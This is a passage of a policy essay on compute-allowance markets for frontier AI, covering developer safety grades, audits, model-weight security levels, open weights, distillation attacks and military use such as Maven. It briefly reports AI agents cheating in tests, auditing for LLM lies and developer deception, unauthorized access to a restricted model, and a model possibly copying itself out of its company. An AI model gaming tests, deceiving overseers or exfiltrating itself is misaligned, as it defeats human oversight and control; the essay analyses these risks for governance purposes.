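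By then OpenAI had used the compute. Under a cap, it would have surrendered the same allowances for the training run whether or not it released the model, and a developer with less strict safety standards could have released it. A shelved model can still do harm, because staff can use it inside the company and thieves can copy it. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release.

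Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises OpenAI's decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Unless someone else can block a release, the value of a in the formula depends on the holder's own judgment, often under commercial pressure.

### How far developers differ

The newest broad comparison of developers is the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades in each domain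 and then across domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall results and the grades in two domains. "Existential safety" covers how well a company is preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
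| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | – | F | F |

The differences behind these grades are large. Anthropic has committed to outside audits and has a fairly detailed safety framework, which is a written policy on the dangers a company will look for and how it will respond. At xAI, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They also found no procedure linking its dangerous-capability test results to release decisions, which suggests a low value of a. Models from different companies may also behave differently. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than their rivals' agents in independent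 tests.

The index is better evidence that developers differ than of how much they differ. Companies control most of the information the institute can see. It has to assume that their official reports are true, and it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. A company can gain credit on these without making a training run any safer, by answering the institute's own survey or by endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

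A regulator would struggle to turn these scores into risk weights, because the grades rank companies without measuring how much more harm a company with a D does than one with a C. Subtracting each score from 4.3 gives DeepSeek a weight 2.3 times Anthropic's, while dividing 1 by each score makes it 5.7 times Anthropic's, and there is no reason to prefer either method. The grades also leave out how capable a company's models are. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies, so a unit of its compute might do less harm than a unit used by a more careful rival with a stronger model.

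A pass mark requires less precision, but someone still has to choose it. Google DeepMind would clear a pass mark of 2 by a hundredth of a point. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether those grades differed by more than that. If the pass mark were a C in existential safety, no company would be allowed to buy allowances.

### What auditors can establish

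Auditors with access to confidential information could give a regulator better evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check the safety and security claims of "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the most advanced. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

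Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. A company could do badly in an audit at any level. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the company. At levels 3 and 4, auditors take even less on trust, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

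For now, auditors can't rule out that a buyer is deceiving them. A compute market would make deception more tempting, since a favorable audit could help a developer reach the pass mark or let it do more computing with the same allowances.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see the inner workings of models, the training process, governance records and how the company allocates its compute. Companies worry about trade secrets, so they might show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

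How much access auditors need depends on what they are looking for. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, its access to the audited model and the number of queries it could make. In one task, the network had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, was decisive. When the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than access did. In a third task, detecting lies by large language models, access to a hidden layer was crucial, but more access did not always help with kinds of lies the network had not been trained on. The first two tasks used small models built for the study, and the researchers always had the right answers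 for training their networks, which a real auditor would not. Even so, the first task suggests that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs would struggle to catch a dishonest developer.

Real investigations can be much more limited. After the Hugging Face breach, according to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside inquiry was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. External audits may soon provide more evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

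Auditors also have to compare a company's written policies with what it does. The Future of Life Institute concluded that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice." It gave Meta reasonable scores for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but found that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. It is unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

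Current methods therefore support a pass mark better than a precise weight. A level 2 audit could probably establish whether a developer runs certain tests, whether someone has the authority to stop a release, and whether anyone has used it. The audit could not distinguish a harm rate of 2 from a harm rate of 3.

### When practices change after the sale

Audit results go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. In the safety index, xAI and DeepSeek both fell from a D to an F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. xAI's fall may partly reflect reduced disclosure, since it did not answer the survey for the summer edition.

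Even Anthropic, the company with the highest grade, has withdrawn a major commitment. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its models came near certain danger thresholds, in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described these changes as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

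Companies that back away from such pledges often argue that if one developer stops while its rivals continue, less careful companies may take the lead. The Future of Life Institute found that some of the four now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorse the option of a pause, but only if other well-resourced developers, including those in China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Reviewers for the safety index called the retreat from the pledges a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

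A binding cap on compute would weaken the competitive argument against pausing, which is that rivals can expand as much as they like in the meantime. Rivals couldn't exceed the cap, so a developer that paused and kept its unused allowances would reduce the total amount of AI work that could be done. But the allowances would be valuable, and the developer might sell them. If the most careful developer did so during a pause, less careful rivals could use the compute instead, and the pause could increase the danger.

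Practices can also become stricter. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei, its CEO, said that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay came nine months after the company dropped its pledge to pause. Whether a company makes, breaks or withdraws a promise is therefore a poor measure of its conduct.

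Changes like these are hard for a regulator to handle. Suppose developers that pledge to pause get a risk weight of 2 and others get 3. A developer with the pledge buys 600 allowances, enough for 300 units of compute, and then drops the pledge. If the regulator raises the developer's weight at once, perhaps in the middle of a training run, the allowances cover only 200 units. If the new weight applies only to future purchases, any developer can make the pledge, buy allowances and then drop it. The regulator would do better to base weights on practices it can check during the run, and to state in advance when it will change the weights.

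### Regulating developers instead of models

Testing, monitoring and willingness to stop all depend on the company, which is one reason to regulate the company instead of each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want the law to apply to large AI developers, which it could identify by, for example, their annual spending on AI research or compute. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

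Most of their argument is about the weaknesses of rules triggered by a model's training compute. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Training compute became a worse guide to what a model could do shortly after the veto, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more computing power for that reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it.

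Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and has to restart. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, training is hard to separate from inference. There are several reasonable ways to count in each case, and developers would have an incentive to choose the ones that keep them just below the threshold.

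A cap on all of a holder's compute would avoid many of these questions. A failed run uses up GPU-hours as a successful one does, so nobody would have to decide whether it belongs to a particular model. Christoph's permits for high-stakes training runs would raise all of these questions, because a regulator would have to decide which compute belongs to which run.

Focusing on the company also covers risks that no test of a model would reveal, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage of safety systems by insiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining whole companies for similar reasons, but Ball and Ramakrishnan both contributed to it, so it is not independent support.

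A regulator can use a spending threshold to identify large developers, but must still examine them to learn which are careful and to set the weight or the pass mark. In a compute market, the threshold would also have to count allowances a company has just bought. Otherwise a small company could acquire enough for a dangerous run before its annual spending brought it under the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules for covered companies should be, and they also see some role for rules about models and uses.

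### Would one standard make buyers interchangeable?

If the law held every developer to the same safety standard, their harm rates might become equal, and a regulator could stop asking who buys allowances. Congress is considering bills that move in this direction. Hashim and colleagues describe three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

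A standard could help even without making developers identical. The earlier sale of 100 units from A to B left society 200 worse off (a unit was worth 5 to A and 8 to B, with expected harm of 1 and 6). Suppose a new standard limits expected harm to 2 per unit, and meeting it costs B 1 per unit. A already meets it. B now values a unit at 7 and still buys. The sale gains the two of them 200 and adds 100 of expected harm, so society comes out 100 ahead. In general, if the lowest harm rate is h_min and the standard keeps every rate at or below h_max, a sale of q units can add at most

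(h_max − h_min) × q

to expected harm. The tighter this range, the less the buyer's identity matters.

However, the range depends on what the standard achieves in practice. Regulators would have to verify compliance using the same imperfect audits they would use to set weights, and a company that passed by deceiving its auditors could still have a rate of 6. The standard would also have to apply to everyone who can buy. The nine companies in the safety index are in the United States, China and Europe, and an American regulator has limited power over how DeepSeek trains a model in China. A standard could narrow the differences considerably within one country, but in an international market it would need an agreement among governments and some way for each to check the others' developers.

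Amodei hopes competition will also narrow the differences. He describes a "Race to the Top," in which other companies copy good safety practices because recruits and customers prefer them. Recent changes to pause pledges did make four leading companies more alike, but only because they promised less. If every developer were equally careless, trading allowances among them would add no danger, but the compute would be dangerous whoever held it. The same would be true under a legal standard set at the level most companies meet today.

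Safety practices also determine only part of the harm rate. Two developers could run the same tests and apply the same release rules, yet one could have its model stolen or intend to use it against other people.

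## The security of the holder's model weights

A developer that tests a model thoroughly, holds it back when something looks wrong and watches its users closely can still lose control of it if someone copies the weights. The developer surrenders allowances once, for the training run, but anyone who copies the resulting weights benefits from those allowances without having bought any.

If B copies A's model weights, B gets the model without spending any compute allowances, and A still has it. Suppose A and B hold 100 allowances each, and each would need all of them to train a good model. If A trains one and B copies it, B can spend its own 100 on something else. Together they then have what would otherwise have taken 300 allowances, although they held only 200. Carbon trading has no equivalent. If a thief takes an allowance from A's account and emits a ton, A can no longer emit that ton, so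 total emissions stay within the cap.

### What theft adds to the harm rate

Let p be the chance that someone steals a holder's model, and let h_thief be the harm the thief would then do, per unit of compute that the holder spent on training. The holder's full harm rate is

h = h_own + p × h_thief.

The two parts add up because the holder keeps using its own copy after the theft.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two equally careful developers each have a rate of 1 for their own use, and a thief's rate would be 10. The first developer has a 2% chance of having its model weights stolen, so its full rate is 1.2. The second has a 30% chance, so its full rate is 4. If the first sells the second 100 units, expected harm rises from 120 to 400, even though both would do the same things with the compute. A regulator that looked only at testing and release decisions would give the two developers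 equal risk weights.

One reason to expect a higher rate from a thief is that many safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that month. Fable 5 has broader filters that block dangerous requests, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. A thief who copied either model's weights would have the model without filters or monitoring.

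### What the thief still needs

To use stolen weights, a thief needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organization RAND (2024). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, or less than $5 per million. A small group that wanted help with a single attack could easily have afforded that, but it could not have come close to affording the training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

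Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that large-scale inference requires advanced chips, as training does, so a thief would still need them to use a stolen model on a large scale. A thief that wanted to serve as many customers as OpenAI would avoid the training run but, on Bornstein and Bedi's rough figures, would need about as much compute for inference every year as the training run took. It would also need allowances for that compute, but only if the cap covered inference and the thief was subject to it.

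A shortage of chips therefore reduces the harm from theft without removing it. If the shortage cut the thief's rate in the example from 10 to 3, the two developers' full rates would fall to 1.06 and 1.9, so the less secure developer would still be almost twice as dangerous.

A stolen model also loses value over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could use 100 units of compute to match a model that took 800 units to train two years earlier. The thief's head start may still be long enough to do serious damage.

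### RAND's five security levels

Companies and outside reviewers often judge how well a developer guards its weights using a scale of five security levels (SLs) from a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 specialists from governments, security firms and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as exploiting outdated software, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. They then set out the protection a developer would need against increasingly capable attackers.

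| Level | Attacks it should usually withstand | Typical attackers | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | – |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks | Individual professional hackers, capable groups making little effort | – |
| SL3 | Organized crime and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
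| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading cyber powers | The most capable states, in a handful of operations | 8 |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. SL2 mostly requires doing ordinary things well, such as updating software and enforcing password rules everywhere. At SL3, the developer assumes an attacker may already be inside, and limits who can reach the weights and what they can do with them. SL4 requires protections built into the hardware. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in use by customers. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements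 for data centers at that level.

The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They agreed that insiders were a major danger. RAND also warns that strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Excellent software security achieves little if a forgotten copy of the weights is on a less secure machine.

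A security level describes the attackers a developer can resist, while p, the chance of theft, also depends on how many attackers try. If attackers make ten independent attempts in a year, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

This makes it harder to set a weight before a sale, because the sale can change p. A developer that buys enough allowances to train the world's best model becomes a more attractive target. If it has no chips of its own, it also has to rent them and place its model weights in other companies' data centers. According to the commentary on its August report, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity is spread across providers whose security varies. A weight that was accurate for a small developer could be much too low after a large purchase.

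### Where developers stand in 2026

Leading developers seem to be around SL3, and none has shown that it could keep out a determined state. In its February 2026 Risk Report, one of the more detailed published accounts, Anthropic wrote that it had built its protections to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make copying files of several terabytes slower and more conspicuous. This standard does not cover state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders."

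The third exclusion, sophisticated insiders, covers more people than it might seem to, because Anthropic defines them as anyone inside the company who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Before May 2025, its standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to Anthropic's record of changes to its safety policy. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company can describe its security as roughly SL3 and still exclude one of the main threats at that level.

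In August, the standard still did not cover state attackers or sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet defend against them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called this inadequate. Anthropic had disclosed an internal system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and he thought its theft would be extremely bad.

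Outside estimates suggest some progress since 2024. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company met SL3. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work. More recently, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in the newsletter Attack Surface AI, placed leading developers at about SL3. All three are informed opinions that outsiders can't check, because developers don't publish enough. In its August report, Anthropic lists ten security controls but redacts caveats on six, without identifying which six.

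Plans for stronger security are tentative. AI Lab Watch, which reviewed companies' commitments, found that Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 once AI systems could do AI research with almost no human involvement, and about SL3 for slightly less capable systems. Google DeepMind repeatedly described these levels as recommendations, and AI Lab Watch saw no mechanism to hold the company to them.

### Known leaks and break-ins

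RAND counts one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. It cites news reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to Attack Surface AI. That account mentions no theft of weights.

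In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. A few members of a private online forum were using it on the day Anthropic announced a limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic's August report describes what appears to be the same incident. Contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get a digital key to the model, and had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

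Stolen access is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. The intruders could only send requests to a model running on machines they didn't control, so Anthropic could shut them out and review what they had done. Anthropic could have done neither if they had copied the weights.

None of these cases shows a state stealing a leading model. That is weak evidence that no state has done so, because RAND reports that most highly capable intruders go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. In its February report, Anthropic also considers the possibility that a model could copy itself out of the company and operate on its own.

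### Publishing the weights

A developer can also publish its weights. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) explains that anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whereas users can reach a closed model only through a controlled interface. RAND notes that guarding particular copies is pointless once the weights are public.

There is a serious case for publishing weights, and *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered an open letter about it in August. Independent researchers can examine an open model without its developer's permission. A hospital or government can run it on its own machines without sending confidential data to a technology company, and users don't lose it if the developer raises prices or shuts down. Open models also leave a few large developers with less power.

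Under a fixed compute cap, publishing a model's weights would also free up allowances. If ten companies each want a model that takes 100 units to train, they need 1,000 units in total. If one company trains the model and publishes it, the other nine save 900 units. They, or the companies that buy their allowances, would probably use those units for something else. That is a benefit if the cap is meant to control the most dangerous uses while getting as much as possible from the rest, but it partly defeats a cap meant to slow AI progress.

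The market may also give open developers too few allowances. Suppose a unit is worth 5 to a developer that publishes its models and another 4 to the people who use them for free. A closed developer that values the unit at 8 will outbid the open developer, even though the open developer would produce total benefits of 9. Selling the unit to the open developer is better for society if publication adds less than 1 of expected harm.

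The case against publishing model weights is that it can't be undone. Users can remove safeguards, and the developer can't cut off anyone who misuses the model. The careful developer in the earlier example released a flawed model in 1% of its runs, but monitoring cut the chance of harm to 0.2%. If it published the weights, it could no longer monitor users, and the chance of harm would rise to as much as 1%. Outsiders might find and fix some flaws the developer missed, which would lower that chance.

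How much harm a new open model adds depends on which models are already available. The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's August report believes that GLM 5.3, which is available without the restrictions on Mythos 5, is just as capable. If so, publishing or stealing Mythos 5 would give attackers little they don't already have. The argument is much weaker for a model that is far more capable than any publicly available one.

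Publication is easier than theft to fit into a system of risk weights, because the developer decides when it happens. A regulator could require developers to surrender extra allowances before publishing a model. If a developer's weight were 1.2 for a closed model and 3 for an open one, it would have to surrender another 180 allowances to publish a model trained with 100 units of compute. The weight for an open model would be hard to set, because the regulator would have to estimate what everyone in the world might do with the model.

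### Training a rival on a model's outputs

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many of one model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but doing it with other companies' models is disputed.

Anthropic defines a "distillation attack" as systematically collecting its models' outputs without permission to train a separate model, while evading controls such as regional restrictions. An attack counts as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the new model noticeably better at high-risk tasks in coding, hacking or biology. The new model may then have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Mowshowitz thought distillation was by far the most worrying thing the contractors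 could have done with their access to Mythos Preview.

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six AI companies based in China of distilling American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

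Developers can make distillation harder but probably can't stop it. Anthropic shows summaries in place of some of the reasoning its models write out. When it trained other models on the altered transcripts to test this defense, they gained clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust." Martindale reports that companies may be able to block direct campaigns fairly easily, but that stopping a rival from buying other customers' past conversations with the model is much harder.

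Under a compute cap, distillation has part of the effect of stealing a model's weights. A rival that trains on another model's answers still needs allowances, but fewer. If it would have needed 100 units on its own and needs only 40 with those answers, it has in effect gained 60 units without buying them. Unlike theft, this can result from ordinary business. The more customers a developer serves, the more of its model's answers are in circulation, however well it protects the weights.

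Knowledge of how to train models spreads even more easily. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the techniques that let developers get better results from the same compute. These exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so an employee can give one away in a casual chat or a conference talk. The specialists they consulted thought attackers of every kind could readily exploit such human weaknesses. A rival that learns how to double its efficiency can do twice as much with its existing allowances.

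Blocking other ways to obtain a model's capabilities can make stealing its weights more attractive. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company expects stricter customer checks and better defenses against distillation to have this effect.

### What a risk weight can cover

A risk weight can account for the danger of theft only if the regulator applies it before any theft happens, because raising the weight later would not undo the copying of a model. The full rate of 1.2 or 4 therefore has to apply from the start of the run, when the developer can still improve its security or decide to train a less dangerous model.

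Raising the weight after a theft could be counterproductive. If a developer's weight rose from 1.2 to 4 when it reported a break-in, its allowances would cover 70% less compute, giving it a strong reason to keep quiet. As with safety practices, the weight should depend on protections that inspectors can verify, with a separate penalty for concealing a break-in. RAND has outlined several ways to organize such checks, including standards enforced by government and certification by an industry consortium.

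A regulator could use the five levels to sort developers into broad groups, but would still have to guess about the thief to turn the levels into numerical weights. If the thief's rate in the example were 50 instead of 10, the less secure developer's full rate would be 16 instead of 4. Inspectors can find out whether two people must approve access to the model weights, but they can't learn from that who might steal the model or what the thief would do with it.

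The security of model weights is a reason to care who buys the allowances only if some holders protect their weights better than others. If a determined state could steal a model from any of them, the buyer's identity makes little difference to that risk. The risk then depends on total compute, and a regulator can reduce it only by allowing fewer dangerous training runs or delaying them until security improves. Anthropic's current safety policy recommends that the whole industry reach a point where theft of weights does not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

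Differences in security between holders could matter more if some reached SL4. By RAND's definitions, a developer at SL3 is vulnerable to operations that leading states can carry out more than 100 times a year, while one at SL4 should be vulnerable only to the few operations that those states treat as top priorities. A regulator would have good reason to give the developer at SL4 a lower weight. For now, differences in security can justify different weights mainly because of the risk of theft by criminals, industrial spies and ordinary insiders.

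## The holder's strategic aims

A developer can test its models thoroughly, protect them from theft and still use them to help one country attack another. Good safety and security practices prevent unwanted harm but do little to stop a holder from causing harm deliberately. They may even make a model a better weapon by making it more reliable and harder to steal.

The holder's aims affect the danger from a block of compute in three ways. The holder may use its models to do harm, its gain in compute may frighten rivals into taking risks, or it may buy allowances only to keep them from someone else.

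### Military, surveillance and commercial uses

The same kind of model can answer office emails or help an army choose targets. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, and AI models mark possible targets. An officer can then compare the available weapons, order a strike and watch the result on the same screen.

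In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven in a US Army corps matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An unnamed official credited large language models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed. A government may therefore be willing to pay far more for some compute than any business customer would.

Whether such use counts as harm depends partly on who is judging. Faster targeting can help a country defend itself as well as attack, and CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, is less sure: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former US official, thinks officers have so little time to review each target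 that mistakes are inevitable.

A holder that uses its compute for surveillance often harms people in its own country, so other governments may give that harm little weight when they decide who can buy allowances.

Most large developers also have ordinary customers, so a regulator would need to know how a holder divides its compute. If s is the share that goes to military work, h_m the harm rate of that work and h_c the rate of everything else, the holder's overall rate is

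h = (1 − s) × h_c + s × h_m.

Suppose h_c is 1 and h_m is 50 (both values are invented). The rate is 1 if none of the holder's work is military, 1.49 if 1% is, and 5.9 if 10% is. A regulator that knows only that the military share is between zero and 10% can't tell a safe holder from one almost six times as dangerous.

### How rivals react

A purchase can also increase risk by frightening a rival, even if the buyer is careful and has peaceful plans. Suppose a buyer acquires q units from a seller, and a third developer, C, responds by cutting its safety testing to keep up. If C uses x_C units and its harm rate rises by Δh_C, total expected harm changes by

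(h_buyer − h_seller) × q + x_C × Δh_C.

Suppose expected harm per unit of compute is 2 for the seller and 1 for the buyer, and the seller sells 100 units. The sale itself cuts expected harm by 100. But if C uses 200 units and its reaction to the sale raises its rate from 2 to 3, that adds 200, so expected harm rises by 100 overall.

A fixed cap prevents the usual response in an arms race, which is for everyone to build more, but it doesn't remove the fear behind it. A rival that can't buy more allowances could still skip tests, steal a model, hide some of its computing or withdraw from the agreement.

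The argument over slowing AI in September 2026 shows how strongly governments react to a rival's possible gain. People in the AI industry had proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying America must stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable. That same weekend, President Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies.

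Trump was reacting to something China might do if America slowed down. A large Chinese purchase of compute allowances would be a more definite gain, with an exact size and date. A public allowance registry would at least keep Washington from overestimating the purchase.

### Buying allowances to keep them from others

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States bought tungsten ore in Spain and Portugal, largely to keep it from Germany, which needed it for machine tools and armor-piercing shells. A government could likewise buy compute allowances to keep them from a rival, and a company could do so to hold back a competitor.

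Buying allowances to keep others from using them doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, because unused allowances reduce the total amount of compute used. The effect depends on who loses access. A state that buys 100 units to stop a careless developer from using them makes everyone safer, but if it shuts out a careful developer, less careful ones may take the lead. If holders can save allowances for later years, the buyer also builds up a reserve that it could suddenly use for a very large training run.

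A registry would show that allowances were idle but not why. The holder might be blocking a rival, saving up for a large run or pausing because its last model failed a safety test. A rule that unused allowances expire would discourage hoarding, but it would also penalize a developer that had paused for safety reasons. A determined hoarder could get around the rule by running pointless calculations.

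Governments can already deny compute to rivals through export controls. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and it tightened those restrictions just before Trump and Xi met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Export controls work only where a government has some legal authority over the seller or the technology. In an open allowance market, a government could deny compute to a rival by outbidding it for allowances anywhere in the world.

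### What Anthropic knew about Maven

Auditors can check a developer's safety tests and security controls, but they have no similar way to check its intentions, and the developer may not know what its customers do with its model.

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified government networks, and Claude later provided Maven's language-model functions. The News, citing a Washington Post report, described Claude as embedded in the system during the attack on Iran. On the first day of the war, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

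Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what part Claude had played in that strike: "We don't know exactly how these models were used" (The Next Web, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web seems right to object that he could not know whether the military had followed that principle if he did not know how it had used the model.

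The public evidence shows that Claude was part of Maven, but not that it had any role in choosing the school. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, says it is unclear whether AI played any role. American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. But a preliminary military assessment also found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

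IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that a later Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

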